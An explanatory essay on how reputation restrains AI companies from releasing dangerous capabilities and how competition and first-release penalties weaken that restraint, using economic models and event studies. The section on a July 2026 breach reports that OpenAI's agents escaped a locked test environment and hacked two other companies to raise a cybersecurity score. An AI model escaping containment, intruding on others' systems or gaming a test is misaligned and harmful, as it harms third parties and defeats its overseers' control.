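# Reputation as a restraint on releasing dangerous AI capabilities, and how competition weakens it

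## What reputation is and how it can stop a release

Reputation can keep a company from selling a harmful product even where no law forbids the sale. In late 2022 Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, but let the public try it only in a few controlled demonstrations, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. About a week after OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT to everyone, Google's managers told staff that the company would not rush to follow, because mistakes could damage trust in its other products.

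The same kind of restraint applies to any dangerous capability, meaning something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm or break a norm (a shared view, not written in law, that a certain release would be wrong). Examples include naming strangers from a photo and finding software flaws to attack. A company that has built such a capability has to decide whether to release it to customers or the public. It may hold back if it expects to be blamed for going first, but it may go ahead if it expects a rival to release first anyway. How reliable this restraint is depends on who can punish a company for a bad release, and on how much of that punishment remains once a competitor has released a similar capability.

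### Reputation as an asset

Economists who study corporate misconduct use "reputation" in a narrower sense than being well thought of. Jonathan Karpoff, a financial economist, defines a company's reputation as the present value (the value today) of the future cash flows it earns by not exploiting those who deal with it. These include customers, employees, suppliers and investors, all of whom can change the terms they offer. A customer who expects fair treatment pays more, and a lender who expects honest accounts charges less interest. When they stop expecting good behaviour, the company loses those cash flows.

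A company that many people dislike may still have a valuable reputation in Karpoff's sense, so long as its customers expect to get what they pay for. Public admiration adds nothing to that reputation if it never changes what a counterparty does. This matters for AI because many of the people a product can hurt are bystanders, who have no dealings with its maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that produces non-consensual intimate images. The victims bear the harm, and the company has too little reason to prevent it. Their anger hurts the company only if it reaches its customers, employees or funders.

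### When a promise is worth keeping

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Klein and Leffler asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. The managers in their model care only about wealth, not about honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot tell before a purchase whether a product is good or barely passable, and the good version costs more to make. A seller can therefore make an extra profit by delivering the cheap version at the high price, but only once, because by the next period every buyer has heard and nobody will pay that seller the high price again.

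Even if every buyer hears about any cheating, reputation can't keep a seller honest if competition has pushed the price of the good version down to what it costs to make. The seller then has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Buyers can work this out in advance, so they refuse to pay for promised quality, and the good version disappears from the market.

The seller keeps its word only if the price includes a premium above cost, and only if that premium is large enough. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money" that consumers pay. Call the yearly profit from honest dealing P, the profit from a single year of cheating C, and the interest rate r. If profits arrive at the end of each year, honest dealing forever is worth P / r today and cheating once is worth C / (1 + r). The seller stays honest if

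P / r > C / (1 + r).

A hypothetical seller earns 10 million dollars a year above its costs while buyers trust it, but could give up that trust and earn 80 million by cheating them for one year. At an interest rate of 10%, staying honest is worth 100 million today and cheating about 73 million, so honesty pays better. Cheating pays better if the rate rises above about 14%, or if the extra earnings from trust will not last.

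| Invented case | Honest dealing (millions) | Cheating once (millions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% interest, premium lasts forever | 100 | 73 | Keep the promise |
| 20% interest, premium lasts forever | 50 | 67 | Cheat |
| 10% interest, premium lasts ten years | 61 | 73 | Cheat |
| 10% interest, and after each year a one-in-ten chance that the premium ends | 50 | 73 | Cheat |

A fixed end date weakens reputation more than the table suggests. If buyers and seller both know the last year of business, the seller will cheat in that year however large the premium is, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality in the last year. The seller then has no future premium to lose by cheating the year before, so it would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Klein and Leffler add that premiums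 may still work if nobody knows the final date.

An AI company can end up in the lower rows without any change in its managers' character. It may expect a rival to take its market within two years, or it may need to show investors fast growth to raise the money it runs on. Research on other industries suggests that this kind of pressure affects product quality. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to distress, had more product recalls and more severe ones. The study used two sudden shocks to industries' cash flow to help separate cause from coincidence. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios) found that airlines' product quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, also falls in financial distress.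 Both findings fit the model, but a company short of cash may simply be unable to pay for quality control, however much it values its reputation.

The model also depends on buyers knowing which company to blame. When customers judge the industry as a whole, a careless company bears only part of the loss it causes and benefits from its competitors' higher standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, arguing that a shared reputation encourages free-riding and can reduce care below the efficient level.

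### The terms of the release decision

Releasing a dangerous capability differs from Klein and Leffler's cheating in one respect. The buyer may get exactly what the company promised, while the harm falls on someone else. Their comparison of a gain now with losses later still applies, with more terms in it. A company that looks only to its own interest releases now if

gain from release − expected legal cost − reputational penalty > value of waiting.

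The gain is the extra profit from releasing now rather than never. For an AI company, that means revenue from subscriptions and business contracts, and the users and attention that help it recruit and raise money.

Expected legal cost is the chance of fines, damages and similar payments multiplied by their size. It is small where nobody can trace a harm to its source. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build human-level AI, points out that liability for an existential catastrophe also deters nobody, since no one would be left to pay or collect. The paper considers requiring developers to post money before deployment, for instance in escrow. The larger the sum, the more valuable the prize has to be before deploying makes sense. Reputation also fails to deter the largest disasters, because it works through future sales and a large enough disaster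 would end those too, and it has no equivalent of escrow to make up for this.

The reputational penalty is the business, staff or cheap capital a company loses after misconduct, beyond fines, damages and the cost of repairs. Before a release, the company can only estimate this penalty, as with legal costs. An AI company might lose corporate clients and researchers. Its older products can suffer too. People at Google worried that users who saw its chatbot produce hateful misinformation might trust its search results less.

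The value of waiting is the payoff the company expects from deciding later, minus the sales it loses in the meantime. Waiting can bring a better product and better safeguards (the measures that make a model harder to misuse), and it can give potential victims time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this for AI that finds software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build something that exploits it. Giving both sides the AI on the same day preserves that imbalance, whereas giving it to defenders first gives them a head start. In the paper's analysis, this restricted release was the best choice for both the laboratory and the defenders. That result assumes the laboratory counts defenders' welfare as part of its own payoff, and the estimates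 of what each side could do came from a panel of language models. In at least one real case, early access has helped defenders. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before that model's public release.

A company that publicly holds back a model may prompt its rivals to work faster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to an AI model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) points out that competitors can also learn from such a warning how far the laboratory has got. In the paper's model, a rival that believes the warning completely may still speed up its own research if evidence of danger is a strong enough sign of a lead worth chasing. The cautious company then has less time in which waiting is worthwhile.

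Suppose a company would gain 100 from releasing a product now, with an expected legal cost of 20 and a reputational penalty of 60, and that waiting is worth 40. Releasing now yields 20, less than waiting, so the company waits. If a rival's release cuts the reputational penalty to 30, releasing yields 50 and the company goes ahead, even though the law and the product haven't changed.

### Other causes of the same silence

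From outside, all anyone sees is a capability that is not on sale. Fear for the company's reputation is one explanation among several.

A company may fear courts and regulators. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported a Google executive's call for caution in the same month as the staff meeting on LaMDA, and gave possible intervention by regulators as a reason for it. Unlike a reputational penalty, a legal penalty does not depend on whether customers mind.

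Conscience differs from reputation because managers who think a release is wrong may keep refusing it even when that loses money. Klein and Leffler exclude this motive by assumption, so their theory doesn't cover any restraint that remains once a company has nothing more to lose. Conscience and reputation are harder to separate for employees. An engineer who resigns over a product acts from conscience, but having to replace the engineer is a reputational penalty for the employer.

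When a company holds back a release, technical immaturity is the explanation most easily confused with reputation. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in October 2025 that the company's early chatbot still had many problems, and that Google had not reached the point where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". His explanation includes both the product's faults and what the public expected of Google in particular. One way to separate the two is to ask whether an unknown company would have released the same software in the same state.

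A company may also keep quiet to avoid alerting competitors. In Ding's model, the laboratories furthest ahead are the most likely to withhold evidence of danger, because they lose the most if a rival tries to catch up. Sellers can also behave well without reputation playing a part. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* lists three ways this can happen: some buyers can see quality for themselves, all buyers spot flaws some of the time, or legal penalties for fraud are too small to make it unprofitable but large enough to tip the balance towards selling good products at high prices. In the last case, law and profit restrain the seller together, and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

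### Three tests for reputation

Internal documents are the most direct evidence of whether reputation stopped a release. At the December 2022 staff meeting, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. A record like this shows that the people in charge considered reputation when they decided, but not that it settled the matter, because managers talking to restless staff have reason to say the company is being careful rather than admit it is behind. Recollections are weaker evidence, since the speaker knows how things turned out. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", but in the same answer he also said that Google had invested too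 little in the technology. The best documents are reviews and memos from before the decision, though a lack of them proves little because companies avoid writing such things down.

A second test is whether the restraint ends when a rival moves, even though the law and the technology have not changed. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and by then it had asked one of its AI teams to prioritise a response, according to an internal memo that Fortune (2023) described. Ten weeks is little time to finish an unfinished product, but better evidence comes from a meeting described in Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, suggested there that a score of 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough for a release. If immaturity alone had held the chatbot back, Google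 would have waited for it to reach the old standard, but Gennai proposed lowering the standard. The threshold for child safety stayed at 100 percent, so whatever protected that requirement was stronger than the pressure from ChatGPT.

A case that passes this test makes law and immaturity poor explanations on their own, but it doesn't show which part of the company's decision changed. The reputational penalty may have fallen because someone else had already taken the blame, or Google may have had more to lose by waiting because ChatGPT threatened its search business. People can also set aside moral objections by telling themselves, "if I don't do it, someone else will." Companies can learn from how the public responds to a rival's release. Pichai recalled thinking that "the window had shifted", which could mean that Google had just learned how many mistakes users would put up with. Showing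 that the penalty itself fell would require a company that followed a rival even though it had nothing to lose by waiting.

The last test compares companies. If reputation is the restraint, companies with less of it to lose should hold back less. *The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of car recalls in the United States between 1975 and 1999, gives some support to the premise that a good reputation leaves a company with more to lose. It reports evidence that a good reputation can be a disadvantage when a product fails, because buyers expected better. The closest comparison among chatbots involves the same people at two companies. Two researchers behind LaMDA pressed Google to release it, left in 2021 and released a chatbot from their own startup the following year, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Their skills and their views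 on releasing chatbots presumably did not change much in a year, but the company releasing the product was different.

But reputation isn't the only difference between a startup and Google. A startup has no search advertising for a chatbot to undercut, and it is a less attractive target for lawsuits. People who dislike caution may also be more likely to found startups. And a small company doesn't always have less to lose in Klein and Leffler's sense. They observe that a seller expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since more of its profit lies ahead, and that describes a promising startup better than an established giant. A large company, in turn, can have little reputation to lose in a particular market. Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, announced in February 2023 that it would put the technology behind ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing,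 which had a small share of the market and little of the trust that Google was afraid of losing.

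## Who makes a company pay for harm, and how much

In 2022 Google's managers could only guess how much a bad chatbot would damage people's trust in the company. Once misconduct is public, economists can use share prices to estimate the company's loss, which depends heavily on who was harmed. A company that cheats its customers or investors can lose several times more than it pays in fines and damages, because those people then buy less or ask for better terms. If the victims are outsiders, the total loss is usually about the same as the fines and damages.

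### Measuring a reputational penalty

The usual method is the event study, a comparison of what a company's shares did when some news came out with what they would probably have done otherwise. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, follow the standard steps. They take 260 days of share prices from before the announcement and estimate how closely the company's shares follow the market as a whole. That gives a predicted return for the days around the announcement. The abnormal return is the gap between the prediction and what happened:

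abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares react to the market, and α is the return they earn on a day when the market doesn't move. The researchers add up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after. They then average these totals across companies, so unrelated news about any one company matters less.

Part of the fall has nothing to do with reputation. Investors mark the shares down for the fines, settlements and clean-up bills they expect the company to pay. If the company had published false accounts, its shares were also too expensive beforehand, and the price would drop even if nobody trusted the company any less. Researchers take both amounts off:

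reputational penalty = fall in market value − legal and repair costs − earlier inflation of the price

Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day its accounts are revealed to be false, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 5.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of that, so the abnormal return is −4%, a loss of 400 million dollars. If investors expect 60 million in fines and settlements, and the false accounts had added 100 million to the company's market value, the remaining 240 million is the reputational penalty.

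*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that faced US enforcement action over false accounts. On average, they lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated, 9% of it reflected expected legal penalties, and the remaining two thirds was lost reputation. For a company worth $1 billion, those averages would mean about $33 million in expected legal penalties and $250 million in lost reputation.

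The reputational penalty is what remains after the subtractions, so any mistake in them makes the penalty wrong too. American cases are prone to such mistakes because news of an investigation, the charges, the fine and the private lawsuits can come out over several years. Armour and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and early 2011. Regulators there announced a case only after they had finished it and set the fine, and investors hardly ever sued afterwards. The researchers started with 341 announcements and kept 40, excluding cases such as those the press had already reported. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. The researchers also found that the loss of profits from the forbidden activity could not explain the result.

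Multiples of this size probably apply only to serious misconduct. Armour and colleagues mention a large study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, and they suggest the study included milder cases.

### Why harm to bystanders costs less

Pollution gives a very different result. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lose market value when they break environmental law, but only about as much as they pay in legal penalties. The figures below come from a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. Fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value in the cases where they were known, but the shares fell by only 0.62% in those cases,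 leaving no loss to attribute to reputation.

Without the cases that first reached the press at settlement, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the loss, though the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of harm made no difference. If investors had expected customers to react to the damage itself, share prices should have fallen further for the worst kinds of pollution.

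The sample ends before social media and before many investors screened companies for their environmental record, so the public might punish polluters harder today. To check this, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result, then repeated the analysis on newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check is not fully independent. Legal penalties in the newer cases were larger in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' market value. The legal deterrent had therefore weakened for these companies, without a significant reputational penalty to make up for it.

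Karpoff's explanation is that those who do business with a company punish it for harm to themselves. An investor who has read false accounts will doubt the next set and demand a higher return for the risk. People who live downstream of a factory may be much angrier than the investor, but if they never bought anything from the factory's owner, they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The owner's customers could, but they still receive the same product.

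Comparing fraud with pollution is only a rough test of this explanation, because they differ in many other ways. The British cases are a better test, because the same regulators announced all kinds of misconduct in the same way. In 26 of the 40 cases, the victims were customers or investors, such as people who had bought unsuitable financial products, and share prices fell by an average of 2.62%. In the other 14, the victims had no dealings with the company, as when a bank failed to run its money-laundering checks. Share prices in those cases rose by an average of 0.24%, which is indistinguishable from no change. With only 14 cases, a real fall of as much as 2% could have gone undetected, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

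The main victims of a bribe are honest competitors and citizens of the official's country, yet *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* attributes about 82 cents of every dollar of share value lost in bribery cases to reputation. The losses were larger when executives took part and when the bribery happened in a less corrupt country. Investors may see bribery as a sign that the people running the company might deceive them as well. If so, harming bystanders can still damage a company's reputation when counterparties conclude that it might harm them too.

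### Which AI harms customers can punish

An AI company can hurt either group, depending on the capability. The table sorts some common harms by who suffers first.

| Harm | Who suffers first | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that a business relied on | The customer | Its contract |
| A leak of users' conversations | The users | Their subscriptions and their data |
| A faked intimate image | The person shown | Usually nothing |
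| A stranger identified from a photo | The stranger | Usually nothing |
| A cyberattack carried out with a model's help | The owner of the system | Nothing, unless the owner is also a customer |
| A catastrophe | Everyone, customers included | Everything, but too late to deter the release |

Reputation should work best in the first two rows. Alphabet's share price fell in February 2023 when its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in a demonstration, and a wrong answer is the sort of fault a future customer would mind. Most of the dangers of a capability are in the other rows, where a buyer may even value what hurts the bystander. For example, a face search engine is worth more to some buyers if it can identify people who don't want to be found.

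In many ordinary uses of AI, too, the buyer is not the person at risk. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public record of harm involving AI, groups together five incidents added in summer 2026 that concern jobs, prices and profiling, including the scoring of job applicants and disputes over rent-setting. In such cases the customer is an employer or a landlord, and the applicant or tenant has no contract with the software company to cancel.

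Companies' statements to investors follow the same division. The United States requires listed companies to disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. Two of its examples concern Alphabet in November 2024. Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to the company's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the kind of risk in the chatbot incident but not the kind that hurt the news sites.

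Across the whole sample, filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Disclosure has grown quickly since ChatGPT's release, with the share of incidents that had no matching disclosure falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, that share was still 96% from 2024 onwards. A company that expects an AI harm to cost it money has a legal reason to disclose it, so these omissions suggest that companies expect harms to society to cost them little. This is weaker evidence than a measured loss, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, and some companies may have left out risks that did cost them money.

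Harms to identifiable people fall in between. Filings covered fewer than half of the incidents of discrimination and invasion of privacy. Victims in such cases can often make a company pay by suing or complaining to a regulator, even if they aren't its customers, but this is a legal cost rather than a reputational penalty.

According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 cite reputational risk from AI, more than cite any other AI risk. Most of these companies buy AI rather than develop it, so their concern could help push developers to be more careful. A bank that expects a chatbot to embarrass it in front of customers has reason to choose a more careful supplier, but it has much less reason to care whether that supplier's model helps strangers make fake images.

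Few studies have directly measured how AI incidents affect share prices. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21%, which would be an enormous penalty, but the sample is only five American firms. In a sample that small, one company in trouble for other reasons can produce most of the average, so the result can't show how much a typical AI incident costs.

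### What share prices leave out

Event studies need a daily share price, and several leading AI developers are private companies or were until recently. Allmendinger and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI, although public databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Investors put a price on a private company mainly when it raises money. By then, the price reflects months of news about products and revenue as well as the incident.

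Private companies may still face a reputational penalty, and for some it could be larger than the averages suggest. A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise money again every year or so, which gives investors an early chance to demand better terms after an incident. They would do so only if they thought the incident threatened their returns. An investor who expects the company to win a large market may prefer that it release sooner.

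Reputational losses are hard to detect in the share prices of very large listed companies. If a company worth $3 trillion lost $3 billion over a chatbot, its shares would fall by 0.1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Armour and colleagues found that reputational losses were proportionally smaller at larger firms. Investors may also have allowed for the risk in advance. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

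Expected regulation pushes the estimate in the other direction. After a serious AI accident, investors might sell because they expect new laws, even if they think no customer will leave. An event study would count this loss as reputational, because there is no fine yet to subtract. Rivals' share prices offer a partial check, since new laws would cost the whole industry, while customers who leave one company usually go to another. The study of five financial firms found that shares across the industry also fell, by 0.13% over three days. Fear of regulation could explain that drop, but so could the shared reputation described earlier, where customers blame a whole industry for one company's failure.

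These problems make the size of the penalty for any particular AI company very uncertain, but they have less effect on the comparison between harm to customers and harm to bystanders. Investors who expect regulation after harm to customers should also expect it after harm to bystanders, which would make the reputational penalty for harming bystanders look larger than it is. The studies of pollution still found no significant penalty.

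### The breach of July 2026

A good test would be an incident that hurt outsiders, became widely known and involved a leading developer. One such incident, in the summer of 2026, involved OpenAI. The company disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents then hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

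Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause training its models, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A pause in training delays future products, but it is closer to a repair cost than to a reputational penalty, because the company would have had the same reason to stop and fix the problem if no customer had heard of it.

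Neither Altman's reaction nor the pause shows how the disclosure affected OpenAI's business. Axios gives no figures for usage, revenue, contracts or hiring before and after the disclosure. Even with such figures, simply comparing June with August would mislead, because demand for AI was growing and a company can lose customers to a rival's new model in the same weeks. A better test would compare OpenAI with similar developers over the same period and separate customers who give an agent access to their own systems from those who only ask a chatbot questions. If customers see harm to bystanders as a sign that they could be harmed too, as the research on bribery suggests, those who give an agent access should have reacted more.

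### Employees

Of all the people an AI company deals with, employees are the hardest to replace. A subscriber who cancels costs the company a monthly fee and may be replaced the same day, but a senior researcher takes months to replace, knows how the company's models work and can take that knowledge to a competitor. Employees also learn of risks before the public does, and many care about people who will never use the product, so their reaction to bystanders being harmed can hurt the company even when its customers are content. In 2018, for example, staff protests led Google not to renew Project Maven, a military contract.

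Two resignations in autumn 2026 followed this pattern. In one, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September and accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Public agreement from a senior colleague made the criticism harder to dismiss.

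David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public in early October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), and argued in an essay for The Atlantic that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He called the company's culture "broken" in an interview with NPR, introduced in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). His Atlantic essay also pointed to the breach of Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Robinson wrote that releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its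 safety measures.

The breach of another company's systems thus contributed to a public case against OpenAI by someone who had helped prepare its launches. How much this hurt OpenAI is unknown. Two resignations don't show that more people than usual were leaving, or that either company had to pay more to hire. Counting every departure from a safety team would also exaggerate how many people left in protest. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and adds that the technology news site TechCrunch did not report any connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

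Most worried employees chose a form of protest that did less damage to their employer. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". An employee who accepts this argument has little reason to punish an employer for keeping up with its rivals, because moving to a competitor would not make anyone safer.

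Employees can also punish caution by leaving, as the two researchers behind LaMDA did after Google declined to release their chatbot. Whether employees push a company towards caution or release depends on whom it has hired and who has already left. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. If many people left a company, it would suffer at first, particularly if recruitment became harder. But it would also lose the people most likely to object to the next release, and might then expect less trouble from those who stayed.

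Automation may also make losing staff less damaging to a company. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Writing code is only part of a researcher's work, and automating it may make the few people who decide what to build more valuable. But other employees' threats to resign restrain the company less if it can carry on with fewer people.

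## Why the first company pays more than those that follow

The first company to release a dangerous capability may suffer more reputational damage than companies that release the same capability later. This extra damage, the first-release penalty, could explain why an industry holds back a capability for years and then releases it within months.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Suppose several established companies could each sell a tool that names strangers from a photo. The first to sell it gains 100 but loses 120 in reputation. A follower gains only 60, because the first company already has some of the customers, but it loses only 20 in reputation. For simplicity, there are no legal costs.

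| Choice | Gain | Reputational penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| Follow | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going first loses money, so every company in the example waits. Once one releases the tool, each of the others can make 40 by following, so they all do. Every company would therefore be better off if a rival sold the tool first, though an outsider might mistake the waiting for agreement that nobody should sell it.

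A company that would make money by going first may still wait, hoping a rival will take the blame. If the penalty for going first were 90, the company would make 10. But if it saw an even chance of a rival releasing the tool soon, waiting would be worth 20, half of the 40 it would make by following. If being first also brings a lasting advantage, companies have a reason to hurry.

A fine that applies to every seller stays the same after the first release. If the fine were 50, a company that followed would lose 10, so the established companies would not release the capability even after another company had.

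### Why the penalty falls

Journalists and regulators have limited time, and the first company to break a norm is news. In 1993 the Japanese electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. Staff at large Japanese companies expected to keep their jobs until they retired, and the press treated the announcement as a sign that this system was ending. Pioneer backed down within weeks, reportedly because of bad publicity and union pressure. A few years later, similar announcements by other companies passed without comment, according to Ahmadjian and Robinson's *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (2001).

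Ahmadjian and Robinson's study covers 1,638 listed companies between 1990 and 1997 and counts any fall in staff of 5% or more in a year as a job cut. They measured prestige by how often a company had appeared in a 1980s ranking of graduates' favourite employers. Large, old and prestigious companies were slower to cut jobs at first. As more companies cut jobs, size, age and prestige held companies back less, an effect Ahmadjian and Robinson call "safety in numbers". The recession could explain why job cuts became more common, but it doesn't explain as easily why prestige came to matter less.

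*Hiding in the Herd*, by Kaitlin Wowak and four colleagues, analysed 3,117 car recalls using a statistical model in which each recall temporarily raises the chance of another. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and contained between seven and eight recalls after the first. The company that opened a cluster suffered a fall in its share price up to 67% larger than those that followed.

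The timing suggests that attention is at least part of the reason. Followers were less protected the longer they waited after the first recall, and the first company's penalty was larger after a longer quiet period in the news. If investors had learned something lasting from the first recall, such as that the defect was common in the industry, the protection should not have faded within weeks.

A recall removes a danger instead of creating one, as a release does. A penalty for going first is therefore harmful, because it gives carmakers a reason to leave defective cars on the road until a competitor has announced a recall. In *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, Roddel (2021) reports that the researchers suggested making carmakers disclose the date they first knew of a defect, as American makers of drugs and medical devices already must.

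A first release leads others to follow only if the penalty falls a long way. The recall study suggests that followers may get far less protection than in the invented example, where the first company's penalty was six times a follower's. If it were only 67% larger, a follower would lose about 72 to gain 60, and nobody would follow.

Attention isn't the only thing that changes after the first release. Customers and investors may also treat a release as evidence of what the company is like, and going first is much stronger evidence of recklessness than following. Suppose that one company in ten is reckless enough to mistreat its own customers. Half of the reckless companies would release a contested tool before anyone else, but only 2% of the careful ones would. A customer who sees a company go first should then put the chance that it is reckless at

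(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 74%.

Once the tool is on the market, perhaps 90% of reckless companies and 60% of careful ones would follow. The same calculation then gives a 14% chance that a follower is reckless, barely above the customer's initial estimate of 10%. This matters most for harm to bystanders, which customers punish mainly when they take it as a warning that the company might harm them too. This protection for followers should last, unlike the effect of a busy news cycle, because following other companies remains weak evidence of recklessness however much time has passed.

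Blame can also move from a company to a whole category of products. Critics can campaign against a single company that sells face search, but once ten companies sell it, they have to campaign against face search itself, and each company might then receive a smaller share of the anger. Research on the arms industry supports part of this explanation. In *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, Vergne (2012) studied public disapproval of arms producers worldwide between 1996 and 2007. Producers that were also active in other industries drew attention away from their weapons, so making weapons did not automatically bring disapproval. The result also depended on how prominent a category was in people's minds.

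In that study, attention spreads across one company's products rather than across rival companies. This suggests that a large company with hundreds of products may receive less blame for face search than a company that sells only face search, though the large company may have more reputation to lose.

Evidence on what happens as more companies join a category comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. When the term appeared in 1998, giving code away broke with the usual way of making money from software. Alexy and George (2013), in *Category Divergence, Straddling, and Currency*, searched for every announcement up to August 2008 in which a company listed in the United States said it would give code away. They analysed the 77 announcements, from 52 companies, that did not coincide with other important news.

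Investors reacted worst to the least conventional plans, such as giving software away to set an industry standard. The study's estimates imply that such a plan reduced the share price by about 7 percentage points more than a more conventional one when almost no company had joined, and by about 3.5 points more by the time 50 had.

The number of companies, the time elapsed and the amount of press coverage rose almost together, so the study can't separate the effect of having more companies from that of investors coming to understand the business. Open-source software hurt no bystanders, and investors' main worry was probably lost revenue, so the result is better evidence that people get used to unconventional behaviour than that they stop blaming companies for harm.

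### Who goes first

In the invented example, a release happens only if at least one company doesn't fear the penalty. Such a company may be new or short of money, and so have little reputation to lose, or its founders may be convinced that the critics are wrong. Clearview AI, a small company that sold face searches after much larger ones had held back, fits this pattern.

The more companies are able to build a product, the more likely it is that one of them has no such fear. If each has an independent 5% chance of not fearing the penalty, the chance that at least one of n companies doesn't fear it is

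1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each company independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three companies and 79% with 30, even though the typical company is just as cautious. The chance also grows over time if circumstances change. If new managers or money trouble give each of three companies a fresh 5% chance every year, the chance that at least one releases the capability reaches 79% after ten years.

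Real companies are not independent. If they share investors, hire from the same universities and watch the same scandals, their fears will tend to rise and fall together, and the chance that at least one releases the capability is lower than the formula gives. If all 30 always had the same fears, that chance would be only 5%. New companies raise it, because people who object to the industry's caution have a reason to found one. Reputation is therefore a more reliable restraint when only a few companies can afford to build a capability, and it weakens as the technology gets cheaper.

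### How one release leads to the next

In the invented example, a single release was enough to bring in everyone else. More realistically, each release lowers the penalty a little, and companies differ in how low it has to fall before they release too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using a riot as an example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join the riot before that person does.

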